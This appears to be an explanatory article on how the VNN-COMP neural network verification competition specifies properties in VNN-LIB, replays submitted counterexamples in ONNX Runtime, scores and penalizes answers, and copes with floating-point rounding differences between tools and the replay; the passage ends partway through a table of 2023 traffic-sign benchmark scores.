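# How the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP checks counterexamples and penalizes wrong answers

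## Background: verification problems, answers and counterexamples

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained neural network and a property the network should have, and tries to determine whether the property holds for every input in some range. If it succeeds, it either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Much of the interest in verifiers comes from the fragility of otherwise accurate networks, which can assign an image to a different class after a change too small for a person to notice. Testing cannot rule out such changes, because even a narrow range around a single image contains far more inputs than anyone could try.

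Robustness to small changes is a popular property to verify, but there are others. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe the field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. The benchmark's network takes five measurements of an encounter with another aircraft, such as distance and angle, and outputs one of five pieces of advice to the pilot. One property its engineers specified is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and closing in.

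The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Dozens of papers on verification appear each year, many with their own benchmarks, and practitioners had trouble telling which tool to use, according to *First three years of the international verification of neural networks competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023). The first edition was a friendly event without a winner. Each team ran its own tool on its own hardware, with 4 to 40 processors, so the results were not comparable. Since 2021 the organizers have run every tool themselves on rented Amazon cloud machines of roughly equal price.

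The number of ranked tools rose from seven in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) to thirteen a year later in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### Instances and specifications

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of one network, one specification and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances. For example, the 2026 ACAS Xu benchmark had 186 instances, built from 45 networks and 10 specifications. The competition's main track had 3,373 instances in total that year.

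The network is stored in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format for moving trained models between machine-learning frameworks. The specification is a separate text file in a small language called VNN-LIB. In *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) built the language on SMT-LIB, the standard notation for programs that solve logical formulas. A VNN-LIB file names the network's input and output variables. Its input constraints define which inputs are allowed, and its output constraints define which outputs count as a violation.

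Here is a specification for an imaginary image of two pixels, which a network has to sort into one of three classes:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(declare-const Y_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_2 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 0.2))
(assert (<= X_1 0.4))

(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0) (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

The first five lines declare the variables. X_0 and X_1 are the two pixels, and Y_0, Y_1 and Y_2 are the network's scores for the three classes. The class with the highest score is the network's classification. VNN-LIB puts the operator first, so `(>= X_0 0.4)` means X_0 is at least 0.4.

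The original image has pixel values 0.5 and 0.3 and belongs to class 0. The next four lines are the input constraints, which let each pixel value change by up to 0.1 in either direction. The last line is the output constraint, which is met when class 1 or class 2 scores at least as high as class 0. A tie counts as a violation because the property requires class 0 to score higher than both other classes.

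An input must satisfy all the assertions at once, which is why the last line needs an "or". If each rival class had a separate assertion instead, the file would describe only inputs on which both rivals score at least as high as class 0. A verifier could then correctly answer that no such input exists even though the network misclassifies some images.

A VNN-LIB file describes a violation of robustness rather than robustness itself, and its writer must negate the property by hand, which Cordeiro and colleagues complain about. The two possible verdicts use the terms of logic solvers. "Sat" (satisfiable) means that some input meets every constraint in the file, so the property fails. "Unsat" (unsatisfiable) means that no input does, so the property holds.

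| Answer | Does a violating input exist? | Does the property hold? | What the tool hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| sat | yes | no | a counterexample |
| unsat | no | yes | normally nothing |
| unknown, or no answer in time | not settled | not settled | nothing |

Real specifications have the same structure but are much longer. Cordeiro and colleagues show part of one for a network with 792 inputs and 10 classes, and say the full file is a couple of thousand lines long. One declaration and two bounds for each input alone take up 2,376 lines.

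### Why a sat answer is easier to check

A counterexample is a concrete input that a tool submits to support a sat answer. For example, suppose a toy network for the specification above computes Y_0 = X_0, Y_1 = X_1 + 0.1 and Y_2 = 0, and a tool answers sat with the input (0.45, 0.38). Anyone can check this input without knowing how the tool found it. Both pixels are in their allowed ranges, and the scores are 0.45, 0.48 and 0, so class 1 beats class 0 and the property fails. The output is 0.03 inside the violating region, and this distance is called the margin.

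If the second score is changed to Y_1 = X_1 − 0.1, the right answer becomes unsat, which no single input can show. The proof has to cover the whole input range. X_1 is at most 0.4, so Y_1 is at most 0.3, while Y_0 is at least 0.4 and Y_2 is always 0. Verifiers automate this kind of reasoning by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer to get bounds on the outputs. These bounds grow loose in a deep network. With only the bounds Y_1 < 0.5 and Y_0 > 0.4, for example, a tool could not determine which score is larger. The stronger tools handle this by splitting the problem into smaller pieces and bounding each one separately.

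SuperSimple, the simplest entrant of 2026, was written by Konstantin Kaulen as a baseline. It first searches for a counterexample by following the network's gradients toward a violation. A failed search does not prove that no counterexample exists, because the search may have missed one. The tool therefore computes bounds once by each of two standard methods, and answers unsat if the bounds rule out a violation and unknown otherwise. Ladner and colleagues counted 1,007 sat answers and 544 unsat answers from SuperSimple on the main track, compared with 1,182 sat and 1,982 unsat from the winning tool, α,β-CROWN. The comparison is rough because the baseline ran on weaker hardware, but a simple search evidently finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, while proofs require much more elaborate methods.

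Those counts also mean that more than three fifths of the winner's answers were unsat, which the rules let a tool answer without evidence. Trusting these answers requires trusting that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never answers unsat when a violating input exists. SobolBox, another entrant, is not sound, as its developer says. It samples many inputs, refines the most extreme outputs found, and answers unsat if the resulting range of outputs excludes a violation. But this range may be narrower than the true range, so a violation may lie outside it.

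Tools that are sound in theory can still give wrong answers in practice. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to bugs in the code and rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. A bug that affects sat answers tends to be noticed because the counterexamples can be checked. For example, Agate, a new tool in 2026, had a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples, and the organizers counted 955 of its results as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. A comparable bug in the part of a tool that computes bounds would leave no counterexample to check, so it would be discovered only if another tool found a violating input for the same instance.

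A verifier can in principle write a proof of an unsat answer for a separate program to check, but few verifiers do, and Isac and colleagues report that the proofs tend to be extremely large. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) also describes a theoretical obstacle. The verification problem is NP-complete, so every sat answer has short evidence, meaning its length grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A method that produced equally short proofs for every unsat answer would prove that NP = coNP, which may well be false. The VNN-COMP organizers describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal.

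### Rounding

The toy counterexample was easy to check because its margin of 0.03 is large. Smaller margins can be harder to check because computers round numbers. Most networks compute in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. The common 32-bit format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 1, neighboring float32 numbers are about 0.00000012 apart. The gaps widen as the numbers grow, and between 16,777,216 (2 to the power 24) and twice that value, float32 can represent only even whole numbers.

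Adding 1 to 16777216 in float32 therefore has no exact result. The true sum, 16777217, falls halfway between two neighbors, and the standard rule for ties picks the one whose last binary digit is 0, which here is 16777216. The addition changes nothing, and neither does a second one. Adding the two 1s together first gives a different total:

```
(16777216 + 1) + 1 = 16777216
16777216 + (1 + 1) = 16777218
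```

Suppose that a network only adds its three inputs, that the specification counts any output of at least 16777217 as a violation, and that a tool submits the input (16777216, 1, 1). In exact arithmetic the output is 16777218, so the counterexample is valid. In float32, a program that adds from left to right gets 16777216 and finds no violation, while one that adds the two small numbers first gets 16777218 and finds one. Float32 also cannot represent 16777217, so a checker that stored the threshold in that format would round it down to 16777216 and accept both outputs as violations.

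The numbers in this example are much larger than typical network outputs, but the same thing happens on a smaller scale wherever a network adds up many products, which is most of what a network does. PyRAT, which came third in 2026, accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on ordinary processors, according to its developers. Many other verifiers treat the network as a function on the real numbers, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) points out that such tools are not sound for the floating-point network that actually runs. The new version of the specification language presented in that paper still allows this approach, but whoever writes a specification must choose between declaring the variables as float32, so that the specification applies to the network in that arithmetic, and declaring them as "real", which explicitly allows the tool to ignore rounding.

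### What the organizers have to decide

A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and scores zero for a timeout or an answer of "unknown". On each benchmark, the organizers convert a tool's points into a percentage of the best tool's points. They then rank the tools by the sum of these percentages across all benchmarks.

To judge whether an answer is correct, the organizers must first choose which program and machine to run the network on, because rounding can differ between programs and between machines. They must also set a tolerance for outputs that fall just short of the violating region. When one tool answers sat and another answers unsat on the same instance, at least one is wrong, and the rules must determine which one loses points.

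## Replaying a submitted counterexample

The 2021 competition had no submitted counterexamples to replay. VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, the repository with that year's scores, lists a verdict such as "holds" and a running time for each tool and instance, but no input. When tools disagreed, the scoring script by default took the majority's answer, so two tools that had missed a real violation could outvote one that had found it.

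The organizers introduced a standard file format for counterexamples a year later, in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022). Under the same rules, if another tool disagrees with a sat answer, the sat answer is correct if and only if it comes with a valid counterexample. That wording has stayed in the rules since, but the test for "valid" has changed.

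### The counterexample file

Each team supplies a script that the organizers call with a network file, a specification file and a time limit. A tool that answers sat writes its counterexample in a format similar to VNN-LIB. The file assigns a value to every input variable and is supposed to list the network's outputs as well. For the toy counterexample (0.45, 0.38) from the previous section, the content would be roughly as follows (this is a sketch, and the exact punctuation may differ):

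```
((X_0 0.45)
 (X_1 0.38)
 (Y_0 0.45)
 (Y_1 0.48)
 (Y_2 0.0))
```

The names are the ones in the specification, so a checker can substitute the values directly into the constraints.

### The steps of the check

The pseudocode below is reconstructed from Ladner and colleagues' description of the 2026 check and is not the organizers' own code.

```
check(network, specification, file):
    if the file is missing or unreadable:
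        return INCORRECT
    x = input values in the file      # ignore any output values
    if not meets(input constraints, x, 0):
        return INCORRECT
    y = outputs of the network on x in ONNX Runtime
    if meets(output constraints, y, 0):
        return CORRECT
    if meets(output constraints, y, 0.0001):
        return CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE
    return INCORRECT

meets(formula, values, slack):
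    (and f g ...)  ->  true if every part is true
    (or f g ...)   ->  true if at least one part is true
    (<= a b)       ->  true if a <= b + slack
    (>= a b)       ->  true if a >= b - slack
```

ONNX Runtime executes the network. The slack is the tolerance, which in 2026 applies only to the outputs. Both "correct" statuses earn full points, but only a plain CORRECT can count against another tool's unsat answer.

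The examples below show how the check treats four inputs to the toy network, which computes Y_0 = X_0, Y_1 = X_1 + 0.1 and Y_2 = 0. The allowed ranges are 0.4 to 0.6 for X_0 and 0.2 to 0.4 for X_1.

| Submitted input | Input allowed? | Computed outputs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.38) | yes | 0.45, 0.48, 0 | CORRECT |
| (0.45, 0.34995) | yes | 0.45, 0.44995, 0 | CORRECT_WITH_TOLERANCE |
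| (0.45, 0.34) | yes | 0.45, 0.44, 0 | INCORRECT |
| (0.45, 0.41) | no | not needed | INCORRECT |

In the second row, class 1 scores 0.00005 lower than class 0, which is within the tolerance. In the last row, the network misclassifies the image, by 0.51 to 0.45, but the second pixel is 0.01 above its limit, so the property does not cover that image.

In the first row, Y_1 ≥ Y_0 is true and Y_2 ≥ Y_0 is false, which is enough to meet the "or" in the output constraint. Input constraints can contain an "or" too, since the competition allows alternatives in both halves of a specification. Suppose a specification allows X_0 to be either between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.7 and 0.8:

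```
(assert (or (and (>= X_0 0.1) (<= X_0 0.2))
            (and (>= X_0 0.7) (<= X_0 0.8))))
```

The value 0.45 fails both alternatives, so the check must reject it. A checker that kept only the smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound would wrongly accept it.

Checking the input and output constraints separately works only if every allowed input may be combined with every violating output. But a specification can tie them together, for example by counting a low output as a violation in one input range and a high output as a violation in a second. An input from the first range with a high output would then pass both checks without satisfying the specification, so a checker has to run the network and then evaluate the formula as a whole. Roy and colleagues' grammar for VNN-LIB 2.0 also allows a single inequality to contain both inputs and outputs, and a specification to include several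 networks or several uses of one network. If a property compares two runs of a network, a counterexample consists of two inputs, and the replay has to run the network on both.

### Why the organizers ignore the submitted outputs

In 2023, some tools submitted counterexamples without output values, and others submitted values that differed from what ONNX Runtime computed. The rules were ambiguous about how to handle these cases. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) reports that the organizers decided to discard all submitted outputs and judge each counterexample by its input alone. The reports by Kaulen and colleagues for 2025 and by Ladner and colleagues for 2026 repeat this decision word for word.

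The check doesn't need the output values that the tool reports, because the network and the input determine the output. Relying on those values would be unsafe, since a tool with a bug could report a violating output that the network never produces.

The organizers give up a warning sign. If a tool's outputs are far from those of ONNX Runtime, the tool has probably misread the network, in which case its unsat answers are also about the wrong network. Nobody can replay an unsat answer, so a mismatch in the counterexample files might be the only visible sign of the error.

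Brix and colleagues also calculated what the 2023 ranking would have been if missing or incorrect outputs had cost a tool the usual penalty:

| Tool | Score with outputs discarded | Score with bad outputs penalized |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 930.9 | 830.9 |
| Marabou | 594.1 | 531.6 |
| PyRAT | 585.5 | 276.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 547.0 | 469.6 |
| nnenum | 441.9 | 441.9 |
| NNV | 176.4 | 176.4 |
| FastBATLLNN | 100.0 | 100.0 |

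PyRAT would have lost more than half of its score and dropped from third place to fifth. The winner would have lost exactly 100 points, the score for a perfect result on one benchmark. These losses are large because each 150-point penalty cancels fifteen correct answers. The rules had never stated a consequence for bad outputs, so discarding them seems fairer. But this means the top three in 2023 depended on how the organizers resolved an ambiguity about file contents.

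### The 2026 reference environment

Once the organizers rely on ONNX Runtime alone, it matters which version they use and on what machine. The rules for 2023 and 2025 name the package without a version number. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues specify the environment:

| Component | Setting in 2026 |
|---|---|
| ONNX Runtime | 1.26.0 |
| ONNX | 1.21.0 |
| Python | 3.12 |
| Processor | the CPU of the hardware that the team chose for its tool |

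The version numbers matter more here than in most software because ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what a network file computes. Roy and colleagues note that a working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had announced no release date. If a team and the organizers get different outputs from the same file, they have no official definition to consult, so the competition treats the output of this version of ONNX Runtime as correct. Roy and colleagues want every verification task to record its ONNX version, which they say people sometimes omit.

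The last row of the table covers more than one type of machine, because teams could choose among three types of Amazon machine. Ten of the thirteen ranked tools ran on the g5.8xlarge, which has 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor (GPU). The other three (nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple) ran on the m5.16xlarge, which has 64 virtual processors and no GPU. The replay's CPU can therefore differ between teams, so two teams that submit the same borderline input could in principle get different statuses. Replaying every file on one machine type would remove this difference and should take little computing time, since a replay normally runs the network once, whereas the tool may have searched for minutes.

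If a tool does its main computations on a GPU, the organizers' CPU replay also differs from the tool's own run, even on the same machine.

### Inputs on the edge of the allowed range

Rounding complicates the input test. Before comparing the decimal numbers in the two files, a computer has to convert them to binary, and most decimal fractions have no exact binary form. In float32, the closest number to 0.1 is about 0.1000000015. In the more precise 64-bit format, float64, it is about 0.1000000000000000056.

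Suppose the upper bound of an input is 0.1 and a tool working in float32 places its counterexample exactly on that bound. If the tool writes out the number it actually holds, the file contains 0.10000000149011612. A checker that reads both files in float64 then finds the input above the bound and rejects it. Whether this happens depends on the precision the checker uses for each number and on how many digits the tool writes:

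| Bound read in | Input read in | File contains 0.1 | File contains 0.10000000149011612 |
|---|---|---|---|
| float64 | float64 | inside | outside |
| float32 | float32 | inside | inside |
| float64 | float32 | outside | outside |
| float32 | float64 | inside | inside |

In the first row, if the network takes float32 inputs, ONNX Runtime receives the same float32 number from both files and runs the same computation. One file passes and the other fails only because the tool printed the number differently in each.

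Inputs on the edge of the range are common. For example, when a step of SuperSimple's gradient search leaves the range, the tool moves the input back to the nearest allowed point, so the search often ends on a bound. In the toy problem, the input with the largest margin is (0.4, 0.4), where class 1 scores 0.5 and class 0 scores 0.4. The second pixel is on its upper bound of 0.4, which becomes about 0.400000006 in float32. A strict checker with float64 bounds would reject this counterexample because the second pixel is about six billionths too high.

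The direction of rounding varies from number to number. The closest float32 number to 0.7 is about 0.699999988, so a value of 0.7 rounded to float32 satisfies an upper bound of 0.7 but falls just below a lower bound of 0.7.

A tool can guard against this by moving the input to the next float32 number inside the range. For an upper bound of 0.1, that number is about 0.099999994, which counts as inside in every row of the table. The move has a negligible effect on the margin unless the counterexample was already borderline. It isn't possible when a specification fixes an input to a single value by setting its lower and upper bounds to the same number. A fixed value of 0 causes no difficulty because float32 represents it exactly, but no float32 number equals 0.1. For a value like 0.1, the tool has to write the decimal from the specification and rely on the checker reading both numbers in the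 same precision.

Before 2026 the organizers also applied a tolerance to the input constraints, which absorbed errors of this size. They now test inputs with no tolerance, so the precision matters. The published rules do not specify it, and it is unclear which row of the table describes the competition's scripts. VNN-LIB 2.0 could help settle the question because its specifications declare the number type of every input. If that type is float32 and the checker also reads the bounds as float32, the second row applies. All 24 benchmarks in the main track had a 2.0 version in 2026, but they also had a 1.0 version, which does not tie the variables to a floating-point format.

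### Failures that have nothing to do with the network

A tool can also find a genuine violation but report it incorrectly, for example by listing the right values in the wrong order. VNN-LIB 1.0 numbers the inputs in a single sequence, even if the network expects a grid of values. If the checker fills a grid of two rows and three columns row by row, X_1 is the second value in the first row. MATLAB, the language of the entrants CORA and NNV, stores grids column by column, so a program that wrote out its memory in order would put the first value of the second row in X_1. The network would then receive values in the wrong positions. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes this mistake harder to make by naming positions explicitly, so that `X[0,2]` is the value in row 0, column 2, counting from zero.

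Number notation could also cause problems. Python prints 0.00001 as 1e-05 by default, but the VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar doesn't include scientific notation. A parser that applied the same grammar strictly to counterexample files would reject the number.

Errors can also arise when a tool reads the specification. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no formal grammar or standard parser, so each team wrote its own parser. Ladner and colleagues report subtle differences in what the tools accepted. A tool that misreads a constraint solves a different problem, and its counterexample may be valid for that problem. After the 2021 competition, the organizers removed one tool's results on an image benchmark because of a parsing bug.

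By 2023, tools lost points for such mistakes. Brix and colleagues list 35 results from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and attribute all of them to misread constraints in a benchmark called nn4sys. But their detailed tables show no penalties for NeuralSAT on nn4sys and 35 on a traffic sign benchmark, so they may have named the wrong benchmark. The tables also do not separate wrong answers from missing counterexamples, so it is hard to tell how many of the 35 were real violations recorded in a faulty file.

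Of the failures of this kind, Agate's in 2026 drew the largest penalty. Agate is an early version of a verifier by David Shriver, who entered without an institution. It runs a simple search for counterexamples alongside a method for proving properties. A last-minute bug in the post-processor, separate code that prepares counterexamples for submission after the search, spoiled them. SuperSimple's equally basic search gave a similar number of sat answers, so Agate's 955 incorrect results probably include most of the violations Agate found.

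Agate's 955 penalties, at 150 points each, total 143,250 points. It entered 17 benchmarks with 2,578 instances, so a flawless run would have earned only 25,780 points. Agate finished last with an overall score of 0, the lowest possible score because the organizers count a negative result on a benchmark as 0%.

Shriver has since fixed the bug and extended Agate's tests to catch similar ones. In 2026 the organizers published their evaluation platform, so teams can now run the same benchmark procedure on their own servers before they submit. Teams already have the network and the constraints, so they can also load their counterexample files into ONNX Runtime and test them against the specification without the platform.

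## Why a replay can differ from the tool's own run

In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that showed a violation on one machine but not on another. Wu (2025) told the participants about them that November in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. Kaulen and colleagues write that the organizers had not noticed the problem in earlier competitions. They attribute it to floating-point rounding, but do not say how many such counterexamples there were or which machines gave different results.

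A tool and the replay usually perform different operations, so rounding can lead them to different results. Most of the leading tools run the network on a GPU, often on many inputs at once, while the organizers run it on a CPU through ONNX Runtime, normally on one input. If both performed the same operations in the same order and number format, they would round the same way and get the same result.

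### The order of operations

Each output of a typical layer is a sum of products, often with thousands of terms. The result of a float32 sum depends on the order in which the terms are added, as the addition example in the background section showed, and few programs add them from left to right. A processor whose vector instructions handle eight float32 numbers at a time typically keeps eight running totals and combines them at the end. A GPU splits the sum among many threads.

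Even two CPU replays can group the terms differently, because ONNX Runtime selects its matrix code based on the processor. The Intel processors in the competition's m5 machines handle sixteen float32 numbers at a time, while the AMD processors in its g5 machines handle eight.

On a GPU, the order of additions can change between two runs on the same machine. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to thread scheduling and to atomic operations, which let threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The paper presents a protocol for checking whether a cloud provider really ran the network that a customer asked for, so it faces much the same problem as the competition. It considers forcing every machine to use one fixed order, but rejects this because it would mean giving up the GPU makers' libraries and redesigning much of the parallel code.

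Batch size, the number of inputs that a tool evaluates together, can also change the order. GPU libraries contain several routines, called kernels, for the same operation and choose among them partly by matrix shape. A candidate that a tool evaluates in a batch of 1,000 may therefore get a slightly different output when the organizers run it alone. The last digits of an output can also change within the same tool if its batch size changes. Agate, for example, used smaller batches on benchmarks with large models in 2026.

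Another cause is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds only the final result. Without it, a processor rounds the product first and then rounds the sum. Suppose a is 1.000244140625 and c is −1.00048828125, both of which float32 represents exactly:

```
exact value of a × a          = 1.00048834085...
a × a rounded to float32      = 1.00048828125

multiply, round, then add c   = 0
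fused multiply-add            = 0.00000006 (approximately)
```

The difference is at most one rounding error per product, but a layer may contain millions of products.

### Number formats

A larger difference arises when the tool and the replay use different number formats. The table shows how precise the three relevant formats are.

| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative rounding error |
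|---|---|---|
| float64 | 53 | about 0.0000000000000001 |
| float32 | 24 | about 0.00000006 |
| TF32 | 11 | about 0.0005 |

TF32 is a fast mode for matrix operations on recent Nvidia GPUs, including the A10G in the g5 machines. It shortens each factor to 11 significant binary digits before multiplying, then adds the products in float32. A developer can use TF32 without noticing, because the inputs and outputs are still in float32 format. For years, PyTorch has by default allowed TF32 in convolutions but not in ordinary matrix multiplications.

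In the toy network from the previous sections, Y_0 = X_0 and Y_1 = X_1 + 0.1, and class 1 must score at least as high as class 0 for a violation. Suppose a tool tries the input (0.45, 0.34998) and its GPU shortens both pixels to TF32:

| | X_0 | X_1 | Y_0 | Y_1 | Violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool, TF32 | 0.44995 | 0.35010 | 0.44995 | 0.45010 | yes, by 0.00015 |
| Replay, float32 | 0.45000 | 0.34998 | 0.45000 | 0.44998 | no, short by 0.00002 |

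The mode shifts the margin by about 0.00017, more than the 2026 tolerance of 0.0001. This input would still pass in 2026 because it falls only 0.00002 short in the replay.

Some tools differ from the replay because they compute more precisely. α,β-CROWN can run in float32 or float64, and MATLAB, which CORA and NNV use, computes in float64 by default. Suppose a tool working in float64 submits the input (0.49, 0.39). The network file stores its constant 0.1 in float32, as about 0.1000000015, so the tool computes Y_1 = 0.4900000015 and finds a violation. The replay has to convert the input to float32, which rounds X_0 up to 0.4900000095 and X_1 down to 0.3899999857. Class 1 now falls short by 0.00000003. The tool's arithmetic was more accurate, but it evaluated the network on a slightly different input from the one ONNX Runtime receives.

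The network's layers can magnify such an input error. For pixels between 0.5 and 1, converting to float32 changes the value by at most 0.00000003. If the network amplifies a small change 10,000 times, the output moves by up to 0.0003.

### Rewritten computations

Software can also replace a computation with one that is mathematically equal but rounds in other places. Convolutions are a common example. In a convolutional layer, a small filter of weights slides over the image, and the direct method multiplies and adds at every position. The Winograd method saves multiplications by combining neighboring positions. With a filter of three weights g0, g1 and g2 and input values d0, d1 and d2, the direct method computes

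```
d0·g0 + d1·g1 + d2·g2
```

while the Winograd method in effect computes

```
(d0 − d2)·g0 + (d2·g0 + d1·g1 + d2·g2)
```

The term d2·g0 cancels in exact arithmetic. In floating point, a large d2 can erase the last digits of d0 before the method adds d2·g0 back. GPU libraries may choose between these methods automatically, in some settings by timing them, so the choice can differ between machines and even between runs.

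ONNX Runtime rewrites networks too. Before it runs a network, its default settings simplify the graph of operations, for example by merging a convolution with the batch normalization that follows it. Batch normalization multiplies each result by a constant, and the merged version multiplies the weights by that constant in advance. A calculator that keeps three digits shows the effect:

```
separate:  1.23 × 4.56 = 5.61,  then 5.61 × 7.89 = 44.3
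merged:    1.23 × 7.89 = 9.70,  then 9.70 × 4.56 = 44.2
```

Ladner and colleagues fix the ONNX Runtime version for 2026 but do not list an optimization level or a number of threads. A team that wants to reproduce the replay should probably leave both at their defaults.

### How large the differences are

In ordinary float32 arithmetic, a standard limit on the error of a sum of n products is about n × 0.00000006 times the sum of the products' absolute values. The limit holds for every order of addition, with or without fused multiply-add. For example, a fully connected layer that reads a 32-by-32-pixel color image adds 3,072 products for each output. If their absolute values add up to 1, the error is at most about 0.00018.

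Real errors are much smaller than the worst-case limits because most individual rounding errors cancel. Yao and colleagues ran four models in float32 on four types of Nvidia GPU, including the image classifier ResNet-152 and the language model Qwen3-8B. For the transformer models, the measured differences in single operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case limits. At the same ratio, the error in the example layer would be between 0.0000002 and 0.000002.

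These measurements compare GPUs with one another, whereas the competition's replay compares a GPU with a CPU. They also cover only single operations, while in a full network an error from an early layer can grow or shrink before it reaches the output. Kaulen and colleagues do not report how large the differences they saw in 2025 were, and no one has measured how much convolution methods, batch size and graph optimizations contribute for the competition's networks.

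Errors of this size rarely matter for ordinary inputs. Yao and colleagues also attacked their own protocol by adding chosen errors to the results of individual operations. The highest success rate was 2.4%, on Qwen3-8B, when errors could reach the worst-case limits, and no attack succeeded when errors were limited to the size measured between GPUs. Such errors are more likely to matter for counterexamples, because the search for them often ends close to the boundary between violation and no violation.

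### Why counterexamples lie near the boundary

A tool earns 10 points for a valid counterexample, however small the violation. There is little reason to keep searching for a larger violation once the tool has found one, and stopping saves time.

The toy problem shows what an early stop can cost. A gradient attack starts at the original image (0.5, 0.3), where class 1 scores 0.1 less than class 0. Suppose each step lowers X_0 by 0.01 and raises X_1 by 0.01, which brings the scores 0.02 closer:

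| Steps | Input | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.50, 0.30) | −0.10 |
| 4 | (0.46, 0.34) | −0.02 |
| 5 | (0.45, 0.35) | 0 |
| 10 | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.10 |

After five steps the two classes tie, which counts as a violation. A tool that stops there submits a counterexample with no margin, and even a tiny rounding difference can invalidate it. Five more steps would give a margin of 0.1.

The tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce do not specify when each gradient attack stops. However, one of SobolBox's methods targets the decision boundary. The tool first searches for extreme outputs, which tend to have large margins, and then runs an attack called Sign-OPT around them. Sign-OPT searches for the shortest distance from a given input to the boundary, so the points it finds lie just beyond it.

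Linear programming has a similar effect. A linear program looks for a point that satisfies a set of linear constraints, optionally the one that maximizes some quantity. Several verifiers use one, including NeuralSAT, nnenum and n2v. The violating inputs of the toy problem satisfy

```
X_0 >= 0.4
X_1 <= 0.4
X_1 + 0.1 >= X_0
```

and form a triangle with corners at (0.4, 0.3), (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4). Common solving methods return a corner, where some constraints hold with exact equality. If the tool asks only whether any solution exists, the solver may return any of the three corners, and two of them have a margin of 0. If the tool asks for the largest margin instead, the solver returns (0.4, 0.4), with a margin of 0.1.

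A solver may return a point slightly outside the violating region. Gurobi, the commercial solver that several entrants use, by default accepts a solution that violates a constraint by up to 0.000001. Its tolerance is larger for the whole-number variables that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck need for some problems. In the usual encoding, such a variable is 0 when a neuron is off and 1 when it is on, and Gurobi accepts 0.00001 as 0. If the encoding allows the neuron's output to reach 1,000 when it is on, a neuron that should output 0 can output up to 0.01 in the solver's solution. In the real network that neuron outputs 0, so a solution that depends on the extra output fails the replay.

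Some benchmarks also exclude violations that are easy to find. A vision transformer benchmark excludes images for which a gradient attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found a counterexample. A power-grid benchmark uses ranges and thresholds that were adjusted until a simple gradient attack failed. Any remaining violations are probably confined to small regions, where margins also tend to be small.

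In the SAT ReLU benchmark, every counterexample has a margin of exactly 0. Its designer, Edoardo Manino, turned logical formulas into networks in which each input represents a true-or-false variable. A violation requires the second output to be at most 0, but any input value other than 0 or 1 makes that output positive. Since the output changes continuously, it cannot be below 0 at a valid counterexample and positive right next to it, so it must be exactly 0. An attack that ends at 0.9999999 instead of 1 has found the right answer to the formula but still fails a strict check. Rounding every input to 0 or 1 fixes this, and SobolBox has a separate search mode for such benchmarks that uses rounded samples.

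### Networks that turn rounding errors into large differences

A small rounding error can cause a large difference in the output if the network contains a discontinuous operation, one whose result jumps when its input changes slightly. The networks in the competition's traffic sign benchmark contain many such operations.

*Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks* (Postovan and Eraşcu, 2023) describes three networks that sort images of German road signs into 43 classes. Most of the weights are −1 or 1, which makes the networks small enough for cheap hardware. Between layers, an operation called Sign replaces each negative number with −1 and each positive number with 1.

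Suppose a number that reaches a Sign unit is 0.00000003 in the tool's run and −0.00000003 in the replay. The unit then outputs 1 in the tool's run and −1 in the replay. If two classes give this unit weights of 1 and −1, one score falls by 2 and the other rises by 2, so the difference between them changes by 4:

| | Number before Sign | Sign | Contribution to class A | Contribution to class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
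| Tool | 0.00000003 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Replay | −0.00000003 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

That is 40,000 times the 2026 tolerance. A larger margin helps only if it exceeds the combined effect of all the units that might flip, so a tool also has to check how close each Sign unit's input is to zero.

A replay can also differ when the input to a Sign unit is exactly 0. The ONNX documentation defines Sign of 0 as 0, but a tool may model the unit's output as only −1 or 1. A sum of an even number of values that are each −1 or 1 can easily be 0, so the network file and the tool need to handle that case the same way.

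The benchmark did cause trouble in 2023. No tool proved a single property on it, so every point depended on a counterexample. Postovan and Eraşcu published an early version of the scores, which differs from the final version in the report by Brix and colleagues:

| Tool | Early scores: accepted | Early scores: penalized | Final scores: accepted | Final scores: penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 39 | 3 | 42 | 0 |
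| Marabou | 18 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
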